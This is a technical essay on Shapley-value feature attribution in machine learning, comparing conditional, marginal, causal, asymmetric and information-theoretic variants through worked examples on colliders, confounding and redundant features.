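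Now suppose the company never recorded usage. The best model it can build from discounts alone predicts 0.58 for customers with a discount and 0.72 for the rest. If everyone got a discount, this model would predict 0.58 for every customer, while the actual renewal rate would rise to 0.70. The effects on the prediction and the outcome now have opposite signs. To make a claim about customers, we therefore need both the right causal structure and a model that stays accurate when the company changes its policy.

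The SHAP package's documentation includes a simulated example of subscription renewals. According to the trained model's SHAP values, larger discounts lower the predicted chance of renewal and more bug reports raise it. In the simulation, discounts make renewal more likely and reporting bugs has no effect, but both depend on how much the customer needs the product, which the data omit. The SHAP values also credit advertising, which has no effect on renewal. An analyst can correct the error about advertising by adjusting for the features it correlates with, because the data include them. Adjusting for recorded features can't correct the errors about discounts and bug reports.

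### Mediators and colliders

Adjustment can also remove an effect that the analyst wants to measure. In the bicycle example from Heskes and colleagues, temperature is a *mediator*, a variable through which another variable has its effect. Among days with the same temperature, the season adds no information about the prediction, so an analyst who adjusts for temperature would find no effect of the season, even though there is one. The same numbers could arise if the variable adjusted for were a common cause instead of a mediator, and then adjustment would be right.

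A third structure creates an association where there was none. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a doctor who measures blood glucose to find out whether a patient has diabetes, without knowing how much the patient ate for breakfast. In their simulation, glucose is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + \text{noise},$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast and $Y$ is 1 for the 15% of patients who have diabetes. Glucose is a *collider*, a variable that two others both affect. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, so learning $C$ alone leaves the probability of diabetes at 15%. Once we know the glucose reading, however, breakfast becomes informative. With a reading of 133, their formula gives a probability of roughly 80% if $C$ is 50, but only about 15% if $C$ is 70. The larger breakfast accounts for more of the reading and leaves less for diabetes to explain.

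If a model returned these probabilities, a large breakfast would tend to get a negative conditional Shapley value. This value would correctly measure informativeness, and it would also match the model's mechanical dependence, since raising $C$ while holding $G$ fixed lowers the output. But it wouldn't mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Eating more wouldn't even change the model's prediction, because each extra unit of carbohydrate raises glucose by 0.4 and the model subtracts the same amount.

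### Replacing conditioning with intervention

Heskes and colleagues designed *causal Shapley values* to account for how the real features affect each other. They keep the Shapley formula and use the value function

$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)].$$

To calculate an entry, we set the features in $S$ to their values in the case being explained. The features they affect change accordingly, while the rest keep their usual distribution. We then average the model's predictions. In the marginal form, by contrast, setting one input never changes the others.

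For a light user with a discount, the prediction is 0.50, which is 0.15 below average. If we set usage first, the chance of a discount becomes 80%, and the expected prediction falls from 0.65 to 0.48. Setting the discount then raises it to 0.50. If we set the discount first, that doesn't affect usage, and the expected prediction rises from 0.65 to 0.70. Setting usage then lowers it to 0.50. The discount's causal Shapley value is the average of its contributions in the two orders, $\tfrac12(0.02 + 0.05) = 0.035$.

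The conditional calculation uses 0.58 instead of 0.70 because it is based on customers who happen to have a discount. The discount's value becomes $\tfrac12(0.02 - 0.07) = -0.025$.

| Value function | Orders | Discount | Usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Both | $-0.025$ | $-0.125$ |
| Marginal | Both | $0.05$ | $-0.20$ |
| Causal | Both | $0.035$ | $-0.185$ |
| Conditional | Usage first | $0.02$ | $-0.17$ |

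Heskes and colleagues also split each contribution into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change when we set a feature but keep the distribution of the remaining features fixed. The indirect part is the further change when that distribution shifts in response. When we set usage first, the direct part lowers the expectation from 0.65 to 0.45, and the indirect part raises it to 0.48 because light users get more discounts. Averaged over both orders, usage has a direct value of $-0.20$ and an indirect value of $0.015$. Marginal Shapley values contain only direct effects.

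They compare the methods on a linear model that ignores its first feature, $f(x_1, x_2) = \beta x_2$. Both features average zero, and the expected value of $X_2$ given $x_1$ is $\alpha x_1$. The data look the same under each causal structure, but the credit for $X_1$ differs:

| Causal structure | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ causes $X_2$ | $0$ | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ |
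| $X_2$ causes $X_1$ | $0$ | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ | $0$ |
| Hidden common cause | $0$ | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ | $0$ |

The rest of $\beta x_2$ goes to $X_2$. The marginal and conditional columns don't change with the structure, so we can't tell from either kind of value whether $X_1$ affects $X_2$. In the first row, the conditional value equals the causal one only because conditioning on a cause with no confounders gives the same result as setting it.

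Heskes and colleagues think people explain an event by comparing it with what would have been normal. Their example is two days at 13 degrees, one in autumn and one in winter. Marginal values explain the predicted bicycle rentals the same way on both days, although 13 degrees is cold for autumn and warm for winter. Causal values take the season into account. This is a good argument for causal values if the reader wants to know why the day was unusual, but not if the reader wants to debug the model.

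To compute causal Shapley values, the analyst has to know the directions of the causal links and whether any remaining correlation comes from a hidden common cause or from features that affect each other. For example, obesity and sleep apnoea may share a genetic cause, or each may make the other worse. Heskes and colleagues provide an implementation for partial knowledge that uses a *causal chain graph*, which groups the features and specifies the causal order of the groups.

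### Using only the causal order

*Asymmetric Shapley values*, by Frye, Rowat and Feige, requires less causal knowledge. It keeps the conditional value function but no longer gives every order the same weight. Its *distal* version uses only orders in which known causes come before their effects. A cause then gets credit for all the information it carries about its effects, and each effect gets credit only for what it adds. In the subscription example, usage must come before the discount, which gives the last row of the first table.

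This method drops the symmetry axiom but keeps the other three, so when a cause and its effect are equally informative, it can give all the credit to the cause instead of splitting it equally.

Frye and colleagues applied the distal version to a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. They required age, sex, native country and race to come before the other eight features, such as education, occupation and marital status. One in 495 possible feature orders meets this requirement. They divided the network's overall accuracy among the features, instead of explaining individual predictions. They measured accuracy as the average probability the network gives to the correct answer. Sex had a fairly small share under ordinary conditional Shapley values but the largest share under asymmetric ones, about three percentage points of accuracy. The difference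 arises because sex predicts later features, including occupation and working hours.

These shares are still averages over people who have particular characteristics. They measure causal effects only if nothing else, such as a hidden common cause or the way the survey selected people, produces the association. In the comparison by Heskes and colleagues, asymmetric conditional values still give $X_1$ a share of $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ when a hidden common cause explains the correlation, because no causal order exists between the two features. The causal order determines which feature orders to use but doesn't remove confounding. Using the restricted orders with the causal value function combines the two methods.

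Restricting the orders also makes the result sensitive to causal links with zero strength. Suppose a model returns 1 if exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature gets an ordinary Shapley value of $\tfrac14$. If we declare that $X_1$ precedes $X_2$, even though $X_1$ has no effect on $X_2$, the asymmetric values become 0 for $X_1$ and $\tfrac12$ for $X_2$. Heskes and colleagues criticize the method for this. The problem matters less when the order is meaningful in itself, as in a time series, where the analyst may want to know what each new measurement adds to the earlier ones.

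Frye and colleagues reverse the order to test for discrimination. They simulated university admissions in which men and women apply to departments at different rates and some departments are more competitive. 62% of men and 38% of women get in, and the gap is due only to the departments they choose. In a second dataset, where the rates are 64% and 36%, men also benefit from referrals that the data omit. They trained a network on each dataset and required department to come before gender. Gender's share was zero in the first case and clearly positive in the second. The method detected the effect of the unrecorded referrals because gender still helped to predict admission after accounting for department. As in any such audit, the analysts first had to decide that the choice of department was an acceptable reason for a difference. Frye and colleagues warn that an incorrect causal assumption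 would cancel the method's benefit.

### Removing the association that a collider creates

Causal Shapley values don't solve the breakfast problem. When we set breakfast first, the prediction doesn't change on average. But when we set glucose first, breakfast no longer affects glucose, and setting a large breakfast then lowers the output. A patient with a glucose reading of 133 and $C = 70$ would therefore still get a negative value for breakfast. Explaining the true outcome instead of the prediction doesn't help either. Neither glucose nor breakfast causes diabetes in the simulation, so intervening on them gives each a value of zero.

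Martin and Haufe therefore treat the feature of interest differently from its context. They observe the feature but intervene on the other features that the calculation has already included. In the Shapley formula, they replace the usual change in expectation with

$$E[Y \mid X_j, do(X_S)] - E[Y \mid do(X_S)].$$

If we set glucose by intervention, neither breakfast nor diabetes affects it, so knowing its value doesn't link them, and breakfast gets zero. Glucose keeps a positive value because it's a sign of diabetes, and knowing what the patient ate makes it a clearer sign. More generally, a feature provably gets zero if the causal graph contains no open path of association between it and the outcome.

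A cc-Shapley value measures association after removing the part that conditioning on colliders creates. It isn't a causal effect, so the positive value for glucose doesn't mean that lowering a patient's glucose would cure diabetes. The values also no longer have to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, because the formula treats the feature and its context differently.

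The values also concern the true outcome $Y$, although Martin and Haufe say that one can adapt them to a model's output. Ordinary conditional Shapley values are the same for both if the model returns the exact probability of $Y$ given all the features, because averaging this prediction over cases with the same values for some of the features gives the same result as averaging $Y$ itself.

Their experiments compare cc-Shapley values with ordinary Shapley values. In a second simulation of diabetes, body mass index (BMI) raises the risk, and both BMI and diabetes affect two measures of blood sugar, which makes those measures colliders. As a result, ordinary Shapley values make a high BMI look protective. The cc-Shapley value of BMI is positive and equals what we learn from observing BMI alone.

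Another experiment used 3,000 randomly generated linear systems, each with eight features and an outcome. An algorithm inferred each system's causal graph from the data. The experiment compared the slope for one feature alone with its slope in the context of a second feature. When the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed the slope a lot, while intervening on it left the slope almost unchanged. The algorithm relies on linear relationships and noise that isn't normally distributed. The simulated systems met both conditions, but real data often won't.

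In an example based on real data, Martin and Haufe used measurements of eight proteins and explained the level of one, PKA, using the other seven. High levels of another protein, PKC, go with slightly higher PKA. Ordinary Shapley values gave PKC a mixed or even negative role, while cc-Shapley values kept it slightly positive, as one would expect if colliders caused the difference. But they fitted a simulation to a published causal graph and computed both sets of values from the simulation, so the result shows what follows if the graph is correct and can't confirm that it is. Their method also assumes there are no hidden common causes and needs two fitted models for every feature and every context.

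### Learning the graph from data

*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to learn the causal graph from data, so that an expert doesn't have to supply it. It uses the PC algorithm, which starts by linking every pair of variables and removes a link when a statistical test finds the two independent given some of the other variables. The algorithm then works out the direction of as many of the remaining links as it can. A second algorithm, IDA, estimates the strength of each causal link by regression.

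Causal SHAP uses the causal graph twice. First, it computes a value function by setting the known features and simulating the others from their causes. Then it multiplies each feature's Shapley value by that feature's share of the total estimated effect on the outcome, and rescales the results so they add up to the usual total.

The second use makes the numbers hard to interpret. In the subscription example, even with the correct graph, the multiplier reduces the discount's value from 0.035 to less than 0.01, because the calculation then counts the weakness of the discount's effect twice. The multiplier also reflects a feature's effect on the outcome, although the rest of the calculation concerns the prediction. A feature with no effect on the outcome therefore gets zero even if the model relies on it, so Causal SHAP can hide the kind of dependence that an engineer wants to find.

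Ng and colleagues tested Causal SHAP on simulated data in which smoking and stress raise both lung cancer risk and coffee drinking, but coffee has no effect on the risk. Kernel SHAP, a common approximation that treats features as independent, gave coffee a value of 1.95 and smoking 3.24. Causal SHAP gave coffee zero and smoking 5.35. The reference value for smoking, 5.22, came from running SHAP on a set of features that excluded coffee. The test therefore shows that Causal SHAP gives a similar result to removing coffee by hand, which is useful but doesn't validate the size of smoking's attribution.

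The true causal effects are unknown in two medical datasets, so each method was tested by adding features in the order of importance it gave them and measuring how well a model predicted the diagnosis. On the irritable bowel syndrome data, Causal SHAP scored 0.8594, where 1 is perfect, and a method based on conditional values scored 0.8589. On the colorectal cancer data, Causal SHAP scored 0.6271 and Kernel SHAP scored 0.6263. Scores varied between runs by 0.01 to 0.03, so these differences are negligible. The test also rewards features that predict well, whether or not they cause anything.

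The method depends heavily on the graph, which the data may not determine. In the subscription example, usage, discounts and renewals all correlate, and no pair becomes independent once we know the third, so the PC algorithm can't remove a link or find a direction. With the same data, giving everyone a discount raises the expected prediction by 0.05 if usage affects discounts, but lowers it by 0.07 if discounts affect usage. More data wouldn't resolve this, and the average of the two answers would be correct in neither case. The algorithm also assumes there are no hidden variables, which rules out the kind of confounding in the SHAP documentation's example.

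Another method, Shapley Flow, gives credit to the links in a causal graph instead of to the features. This can show the route by which a feature affects the prediction, but a wrong or missing link still puts the credit in the wrong place.

### When the answers agree

A simpler measure can sometimes show that a feature has no effect. Raskutti and colleagues study when the functional, statistical and risk-based definitions of irrelevance agree with each other and with a causal definition. Their target $Y$ can be the outcome or the model's prediction. The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of".

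| Notion | Feature $j$ is irrelevant if |
|---|---|
| Functional | $f(x) = g(x_{-j})$ for some function $g$ and every input $x$ |
| Marginal statistical | $Y \perp X_j$ |
| Conditional statistical | $Y \perp X_j \mid X_{-j}$ |
| Risk-based | $R^*_{-j} = R^*$ |
| Causal | $P(Y \mid do(X_j = a))$ is the same for every value $a$ |

Here $R^*$ and $R^*_{-j}$ are the lowest expected errors that a chosen class of models can achieve with and without feature $j$.

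Their first lemma is that functional and conditional irrelevance coincide if the features determine $Y$ exactly, no feature is redundant, the function is reasonably smooth, and the feature varies enough when the others are known. For yes-or-no features, it's enough that every combination of values occurs. If $Y$ is the output of an ordinary model, the features determine it by definition, so an analyst only has to check for redundancy and sufficient variation.

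Both main conditions matter. If two features are always equal and the model averages them, the function uses both, but each is conditionally irrelevant. If the features don't determine $Y$, the function can ignore a feature that is informative about $Y$. In one simulation by Raskutti and colleagues, some features set the average of $Y$ and others set only how widely $Y$ varies around that average. The function for the average ignores the second group, but those features are still informative about the distribution of $Y$.

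By the lemma for randomised features, marginal and causal irrelevance are equivalent when an experimenter assigns a feature at random and every value of interest can occur. The feature is then independent of $Y$ exactly when setting it has no effect on $Y$. Suppose the software company gave out discounts by tossing a coin. Heavy and light users would be equally likely to get one, and the difference in renewal rates between users with and without a discount would be the effect of the discount.

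When a feature isn't randomised, it can be informative about an outcome without affecting it. Raskutti and colleagues simulate this with hidden variables that affect both the outcome and, with some noise, the recorded features. These features predict the outcome, but changing them doesn't change it. A feature can also have an effect without being informative. If the staff gave discounts to 62.5% of light users and 37.5% of heavy users, 65% of customers with a discount would renew, as would 65% of those without one. Knowing only whether a customer got a discount would not help us predict renewal, although the discount would still raise every customer's probability of renewing by 10 percentage points.

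If feature $j$ is independent of all the others and adds no information once they are known, it's also uninformative on its own. This need not hold when features are correlated, as the redundant $X_2$ in the two-feature example shows. Even among independent features, one that is uninformative on its own can add information when combined with the others. For example, if $Y$ is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, neither coin alone gives any information about $Y$, but together they determine it. An analyst who screens features one at a time would therefore discard both.

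Risk-based and conditional irrelevance coincide if the class of models is rich enough and the measure of error rewards predicting the whole distribution of $Y$. Raskutti and colleagues give an example where they differ, with $X_2 = X_1^2$ and $Y = X_2$. $X_2$ adds no information to $X_1$, but a linear model can't square $X_1$, so removing $X_2$ increases its error.

These results don't justify inferring a causal effect from a conditional test. A feature that affects the outcome only through a mediator is conditionally irrelevant given the mediator, even if changing the feature would change the outcome. A Shapley value of zero isn't conclusive either, because positive contributions in some contexts can cancel negative ones in others.

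The lemmas also concern only whether importance is zero, and two measures that agree on this can differ greatly in size. In the two-feature example, switching $X_1$ always changes the model's output by 1. When the two features agree in 90% of cases, $X_1$ adds 0.47 bits of information about the prediction to what $X_2$ already tells us. When they agree in 99.9% of cases, it adds only 0.01 bits, although switching it still changes the output by 1. If a feature is randomised and considered alone, the expected outcome among cases with a given value does equal the expected outcome if everyone had that value. But the feature's Shapley value averages over contexts that include other features, which the experimenter may not have randomised.

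## Choosing the quantity to report and sharing it among features

An analyst who has decided to measure informativeness still has to choose a unit and decide what to assume we already know about the case before observing the feature. The second choice can change the result a lot. In the two-feature example, observing $X_2$ raises the expected prediction by 0.4 if we know nothing else, but doesn't change it if we already know $X_1$.

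### Units for a single case

Observing $X_2 = 1$ raises the probability that the model returns 1 from $q = 0.5$ to $q' = 0.9$. There are three common ways to turn this change into a number:

$$q' - q = 0.4, \qquad \log_2\frac{q'}{q} \approx 0.85 \text{ bits}, \qquad \log_2\frac{q'}{1-q'} - \log_2\frac{q}{1-q} \approx 3.17 \text{ bits}.$$

The first is the change in the expected prediction. The second is the log ratio of the probabilities, where one bit means the probability has doubled. The third is the *weight of evidence*, the change in the log odds, where one bit means the odds have doubled. Here the odds rise from 1:1 to 9:1. *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances* (Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, 2008) proposed all three. It compared a classifier's probability when it has every feature with its probability when one is missing.

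All three are local and have a sign. If we observe $X_2 = 0$ instead, they become $-0.4$, $-2.32$ bits and $-3.17$ bits. They can still rank observations very differently, especially when probabilities are close to 0 or 1:

| Probability before and after | Difference | Log ratio | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.010 | 0.009 | 3.32 bits | 3.33 bits |
| 0.500 to 0.509 | 0.009 | 0.03 bits | 0.05 bits |
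| 0.990 to 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.01 bits | 3.33 bits |

A bank that wants to know how many more transactions its model will flag needs the difference. An investigator looking for signs of rare fraud will care more that the first observation makes a flag ten times as likely. In the last row, the probability of a "no" falls tenfold while that of a "yes" hardly changes, so the log ratio depends on which answer we ask about, but the weight of evidence has the same size for both.

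The weight of evidence is infinite if an observation determines the prediction, as $X_1 = 1$ does in the example. All the features together always determine an ordinary model's output, so a yes-or-no prediction leaves no finite total to divide using Shapley values. If the model returns a probability strictly between 0 and 1, the analyst can use the log odds of the expected prediction instead.

### Averages over a population

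The signed changes in the expected prediction average to zero over the population, but their squares average to the *explained variance*, $\mathrm{Var}(E[f(X) \mid X_2])$. In the example, every case has a change of 0.4 or $-0.4$, so the explained variance is 0.16. The total variance of the predictions is 0.25, so $X_2$ alone accounts for 64% of it.

We can also average the log ratio for the prediction that the model actually gives. This ratio is 0.85 bits in the 90% of cases where the features agree and $-2.32$ bits in the rest, so the average is 0.53 bits. This average is the *mutual information* between $X_2$ and the prediction. It equals the average reduction in the prediction's *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty, when we observe $X_2$. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) explains entropy with coins. A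 fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads 99% of the time has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. The prediction's entropy is 1 bit before we observe $X_2$, the same as a fair coin's, and 0.47 bits afterwards.

| Quantity | Value for $X_2$ | Scope | Signed | Can change when only the spread changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in expected prediction | 0.4 | Local | Yes | No |
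| Log ratio of probabilities | 0.85 bits | Local | Yes | Yes |
| Weight of evidence | 3.17 bits | Local | Yes | Yes |
| Mutual information | 0.53 bits | Global | No | Yes |
| Explained variance | 0.16 of 0.25 | Global | No | No |

Other measures of dependence would also work. *The Berkelmans-Pries Feature Importance Method* (2023), for example, applies the Shapley formula to a general measure of how strongly a target depends on a set of features.

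None of these quantities changes if we record a feature in other units, or replace it with any other variable from which we can recover it exactly. But changing the scale of the prediction can change how much variance a feature explains. A feature can explain much of the variance in predicted probabilities and little of the variance in their log odds, or the reverse. Mutual information is the same on both scales.

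### Information about the spread

The last column of the table matters for numerical predictions but not for yes-or-no predictions, where the expected value determines the whole distribution. Suppose an insurer's model sets a premium of $50 + x_1 x_2$, where $x_1$ is $-1$ or $1$, $x_2$ is 1 or 10, and all four combinations are equally common. The possible premiums are 40, 49, 51 and 60. Once we observe $x_2 = 10$, only 40 and 60 remain. The expected premium is still 50, so the change in expectation is zero. The variance that $x_2$ explains on its own is also zero. The mutual information is 1 bit, because observing $x_2$ always reduces four equally likely premiums to two. The log ratio and the weight of evidence can also be nonzero when we apply them to a particular event. For example, the probability of a premium above 55 rises from a quarter to a half, which is 1 bit by the log ratio and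 1.58 bits by the weight of evidence.

Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, start from a similar example about an outcome $Y$. Its mean is one feature, $X$, and its standard deviation is another, $Z$. Ordinary Shapley values give all the credit to $X$, although anyone who wants to put a margin of error on $Y$ needs $Z$. Watson and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but change the value function. The options they compare include $v_{KL}$, which Jethani and colleagues used in an earlier method called SHAP-KL, and $v_{IG}$, which Watson and colleagues introduce themselves:

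$$v_{KL}(S) = -D_{KL}\bigl(p_{Y \mid x} \,\|\, p_{Y \mid x_S}\bigr), \qquad v_{IG}(S) = -H(Y \mid x_S).$$

$p_{Y \mid x}$ is the distribution of $Y$ given all the features of the case, and $p_{Y \mid x_S}$ is its distribution given only the known ones. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* $D_{KL}$ is the average number of extra bits needed to describe $Y$ with a code designed for the second distribution when $Y$ actually follows the first. A feature gets credit under $v_{KL}$ for bringing the second distribution closer to the first, and under $v_{IG}$ for reducing the entropy $H$.

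We can apply both to a prediction by replacing $Y$ with $f(X)$. If the prediction takes discrete values such as 0 and 1, $v_{KL}(S)$ becomes the log probability of the actual prediction given the known features, and each contribution is a log ratio. For the case $(1,1)$, the Shapley values are 0.58 bits for $X_1$ and 0.42 for $X_2$ under $v_{KL}$, and 0.73 and 0.27 under $v_{IG}$. Both pairs sum to 1 bit, the uncertainty about the prediction before we observe any features.

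The case $(1,0)$ shows how the two versions differ. The model returns 1, but observing $X_2 = 0$ leads us to expect 0. When we observe $X_2$ first, its contribution is $-2.32$ bits under $v_{KL}$, because the observation is misleading, and $+0.53$ bits under $v_{IG}$, because the observation still makes us more certain. Entropy can also stay the same when the expected prediction changes a lot. If an observation raises the probability of a 1 from 0.2 to 0.8, the entropy is 0.72 bits both before and after. Watson and colleagues prove that exact coincidences like this are exceptional, but they warn that approximate ones may be common in finite samples.

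Dependence cannot go undetected in this way across a whole population. Watson and colleagues show that a feature's contribution to a given set $S$ is zero in every case exactly when the feature and the target are conditionally independent given $S$. If the value function is the conditional expectation, conditional independence still implies a contribution of zero, but the premium example shows that a contribution of zero in every case does not imply conditional independence.

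Analysts should be careful when they borrow the software, because Watson and colleagues use a third value function in their experiments, the entropy of $Y$ given *all* the features, averaged over cases that share the known values. Koenen and colleagues use a similar one because $v_{IG}$ requires the distribution of $Y$ for every subset of features, which they consider intractable. These versions are useful for finding which features make an outcome hard to predict. In one test by Watson and colleagues, five of ten features set an outcome's mean and the other five set its variance. The attributions for each quantity clustered around zero for the five features that didn't affect it. But if the target is the output of an ordinary model, the full set of features determines it and leaves no entropy. The value function is then zero for every subset, so every feature gets an attribution of zero,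 however informative it is.

When a prediction has several parts, we must also choose whether to explain them separately or jointly. Suppose a model forecasts rain or no rain for two successive hours, and a feature determines only whether the two forecasts agree. Observing the feature may give us no information about either forecast on its own but 1 bit about the pair. Koenen and colleagues point out that methods that explain each part separately assign such a feature zero. They therefore also attribute the joint entropy of all the parts, and show that this attribution splits exactly into one term for each part given the parts before it.

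### Observing a feature first, last or on average

We can combine any of these units with any assumption about which features we have already observed. If we observe feature $i$ first, its contribution is $v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$, and if we observe it last, its contribution is $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$. The Shapley value averages the feature's contribution over every order in which we could observe the features. With only two features, it is the midpoint of the first and last contributions.

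The table gives the change in the expected prediction for five features. In the exclusive-or row, the model returns 1 when exactly one of two independent fair bits is 1, and it returns 1 in the case shown. The discount is from the subscription example, for a light user.

| Feature | First | Last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$, which the model uses | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| $X_2$, which agrees with $X_1$ in 90% of cases | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
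| One of two identical features | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| One of the bits in an exclusive-or | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The discount | $-0.07$ | 0.02 | $-0.025$ |

The two exclusive-or bits are informative only as a pair, whereas either of two identical features is as informative as both together. Each feature has a Shapley value of 0.25 in both cases, so a reader who sees only the Shapley values can't tell the cases apart.

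The sign of the discount's contribution depends on whether we already know the customer's usage, and the average of $-0.025$ describes neither situation. With other numbers, the two contributions could cancel exactly. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that a Shapley value can be zero for a feature that is relevant to the prediction and nonzero for one that isn't. The paper defines relevance in terms of the model's function, so nonzero credit for an irrelevant feature need not be an error when we want to measure informativeness. A zero for an informative feature would be misleading whether we want to measure informativeness or relevance.

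A feature's contributions can't cancel out when we use explained variance or mutual information. On average, knowing more never makes us worse at predicting, so every contribution is zero or positive, and the Shapley value is zero only if the feature adds nothing in any context.

Specialists in *sensitivity analysis*, the study of how variation in a model's inputs affects its output, have long used the two extremes for variance. Mase and colleagues describe them as the closed and total *Sobol' indices*. The closed index corresponds to observing the feature first, and the total index to observing it last. If the inputs are independent, the closed index is never larger than the total index, and the Shapley value lies between them. Dependence can reverse this order, as it does for $X_2$, where the closed index is 0.16, the total index is 0 and the Shapley value is 0.08.

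*Shapley Effects for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Song, Nelson and Staum, 2016) proposed using the Shapley value of explained variance for dependent inputs. The resulting values are called *Shapley effects*. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) argued for them over earlier extensions of variance analysis, which could give a variable negative importance and didn't work at all for some ordinary distributions, including correlated Gaussian ones. Shapley effects are never negative and remain well defined when some combinations of features can't occur. For two standard Gaussian features with correlation $\rho$ and the model $f = x_1$, the unused $x_2$ gets a share of $\rho^2/2$. The same formula gives the 32% share of $X_2$ in the yes-or-no example, where the correlation is 0.8.

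Owen and Prieur also defend a more extreme result. Suppose $f = 10^6 x_1 + x_2$, and $x_1$ is always exactly $10^6$ times $x_2$. The two features get equal Shapley effects, even though the model is far more sensitive to $x_1$ and $x_1$ varies far more. Owen and Prieur find this reasonable because either feature alone determines the output. The equal split is reasonable if we want to know what we learn from observing a feature, but it would be a poor guide to how the model responds to a change in one input.

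The right position depends on who will observe the feature. An outsider who learns only an applicant's postcode observes it first. A loan officer who has a complete file and is considering whether to ask for one more document would observe that document last. No one observes a feature in every possible order, and Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, doubt that averaging over every context is a sensible summary. The argument for averaging is that the resulting Shapley values sum to the total information available, which is 1 bit in both the exclusive-or and the 90% example. In the exclusive-or, the first contributions sum to 0 bits and the last to 2. In the 90% example, the first contributions sum to 1.53 bits and the last to 0.47.

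### How copies divide the credit

Adding up has a cost, which is that each feature's share depends on which other features the analyst includes. Kumar and colleagues show this with a model that has two features, $A$ and $B$, and then a third, $C$, that always equals $B$. Write $\Delta(A \mid B)$ for the change that $A$ makes when we already know $B$, and $\Delta(A)$ for the change it makes first. Without $C$, the Shapley value of $A$ is

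$$\phi_A = \tfrac12 \Delta(A) + \tfrac12 \Delta(A \mid B).$$

With $C$, there are three features, and $A$ comes first in only a third of the orders. In the rest, at least one of the identical pair comes before it, so

$$\phi_A = \tfrac13 \Delta(A) + \tfrac23 \Delta(A \mid B), \qquad \phi_B = \phi_C = \tfrac13 \Delta(B) + \tfrac16 \Delta(B \mid A).$$

The copy adds no information and needn't affect any prediction, but it changes the attributions of both original features.

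Adding a copy of $X_2$ to the two-feature example lowers the Shapley value of $X_1$ from 0.3 to 0.23. $X_2$ and its copy get 0.13 each, or 0.27 together, whereas $X_2$ alone had 0.2. With nine identical versions of $X_2$, the value of $X_1$ falls to 0.14 and the nine versions get 0.04 each, or 0.36 together, even though the model still uses only $X_1$.

Suppose instead that we copy $X_1$, so that the model is $f = X_1$ and the table contains $k$ identical copies of $X_1$ in total and no other features. Whichever copy comes first in an order gets the whole 0.5 and the others get nothing. Each copy comes first in $1/k$ of the orders, so its Shapley value is $0.5/k$. With ten copies, each has a Shapley value of 0.05, yet observing any one of them still moves the expected prediction from 0.5 to 1. A small Shapley value is therefore no evidence that a feature is uninformative. Cho and Joseph (2026),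 in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, describe the same problem for explained variance. When $p$ inputs are perfectly correlated, each gets a share of $1/p$, which shrinks towards zero as $p$ grows, and the total index of every input is already zero.

Exact copies are rare, but near-copies are common. A credit file may contain an applicant's income for each of the last twelve months, and each month will look less important than a single column for yearly income would. Kumar and colleagues describe a sensitive feature that correlates perfectly with a non-sensitive one. Two auditors of the same model will report different values for the sensitive feature if only one of them includes the non-sensitive one. A developer could make a proxy look harmless by adding more versions of it to the explanation. Features that carry no information in any context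 don't cause this problem, because they get zero and leave the other values unchanged.

### Responses to the problem

Any rule that shares out the whole 0.5 and treats identical features alike has to give each of $k$ exact copies $0.5/k$, so a better averaging formula won't solve the problem. To avoid that, the analyst has to change which features count as separate, treat identical features differently from one another, or let the shares add up to something other than 0.5.

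**Grouping.** The analyst can treat several features as one, so that they become known together. If $X_2$ and its copies form a group, the group gets 0.2 and $X_1$ gets 0.3, however many copies there are. This works well when the grouping is obvious, as with twelve months of income, but is harder when features overlap only partly. If the analyst groups $X_1$ and $X_2$ because they agree in 90% of cases, the group gets 0.5 and the explanation no longer distinguishes between them. The analyst should therefore choose the groups based on the question, before seeing the attributions, and report them with the results.

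**Using a known order.** If one feature causes its copy, the asymmetric Shapley values of Frye and colleagues can give the cause all the credit, so adding the copy leaves the other values unchanged. Kumar and colleagues accept that this handles redundant features, but consider the method's sensitivity to prior causal knowledge a significant limitation. The method doesn't help when neither feature causes the other, as with two records of the same measurement.

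**Reporting the extremes.** The first contribution of a feature doesn't depend on which other features are in the table. With ten copies of $X_1$, it is 0.5 for every copy. This makes it the most direct measure of what observing one feature tells us, as long as the reader doesn't add the values up. The last contribution shows whether the information is also available elsewhere. A high first value and a last value near zero indicate a redundant feature, while the opposite pattern indicates a feature that is informative only in combination with others. Computing both extremes for twenty features requires 42 entries of the value function, whereas exact Shapley values require more than a million.

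**Replacing the Shapley average.** Cho and Joseph think a feature shouldn't get credit for its correlation with another, and they build on a measure by Herin and colleagues called *proportional marginal effects*. This measure still averages over orders, and the shares still sum to the whole, but it weights the orders unequally, based on how much variance each set of features accounts for once we know all the others. Cho and Joseph add a first step that selects the features needed to predict the target and gives the others zero. For the model $x_1 + x_2 + 0.001 x_3$, where $x_1$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.9 and $x_2$ is independent of both, the Shapley effect of $x_3$ is 20% and its proportional marginal effect is 0.00005%.

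The smaller number is better for choosing which inputs to keep, but it is wrong as a measure of informativeness, because observing $x_3$ alone accounts for 41% of the variance in the predictions. In the two-feature example, $X_2$ likewise gets zero although it accounts for 64% on its own. The method doesn't solve the problem of exact copies either. It treats identical features alike, so they still split the credit equally. The selection step also assumes a single smallest set of sufficient inputs, but there are several when features are identical.

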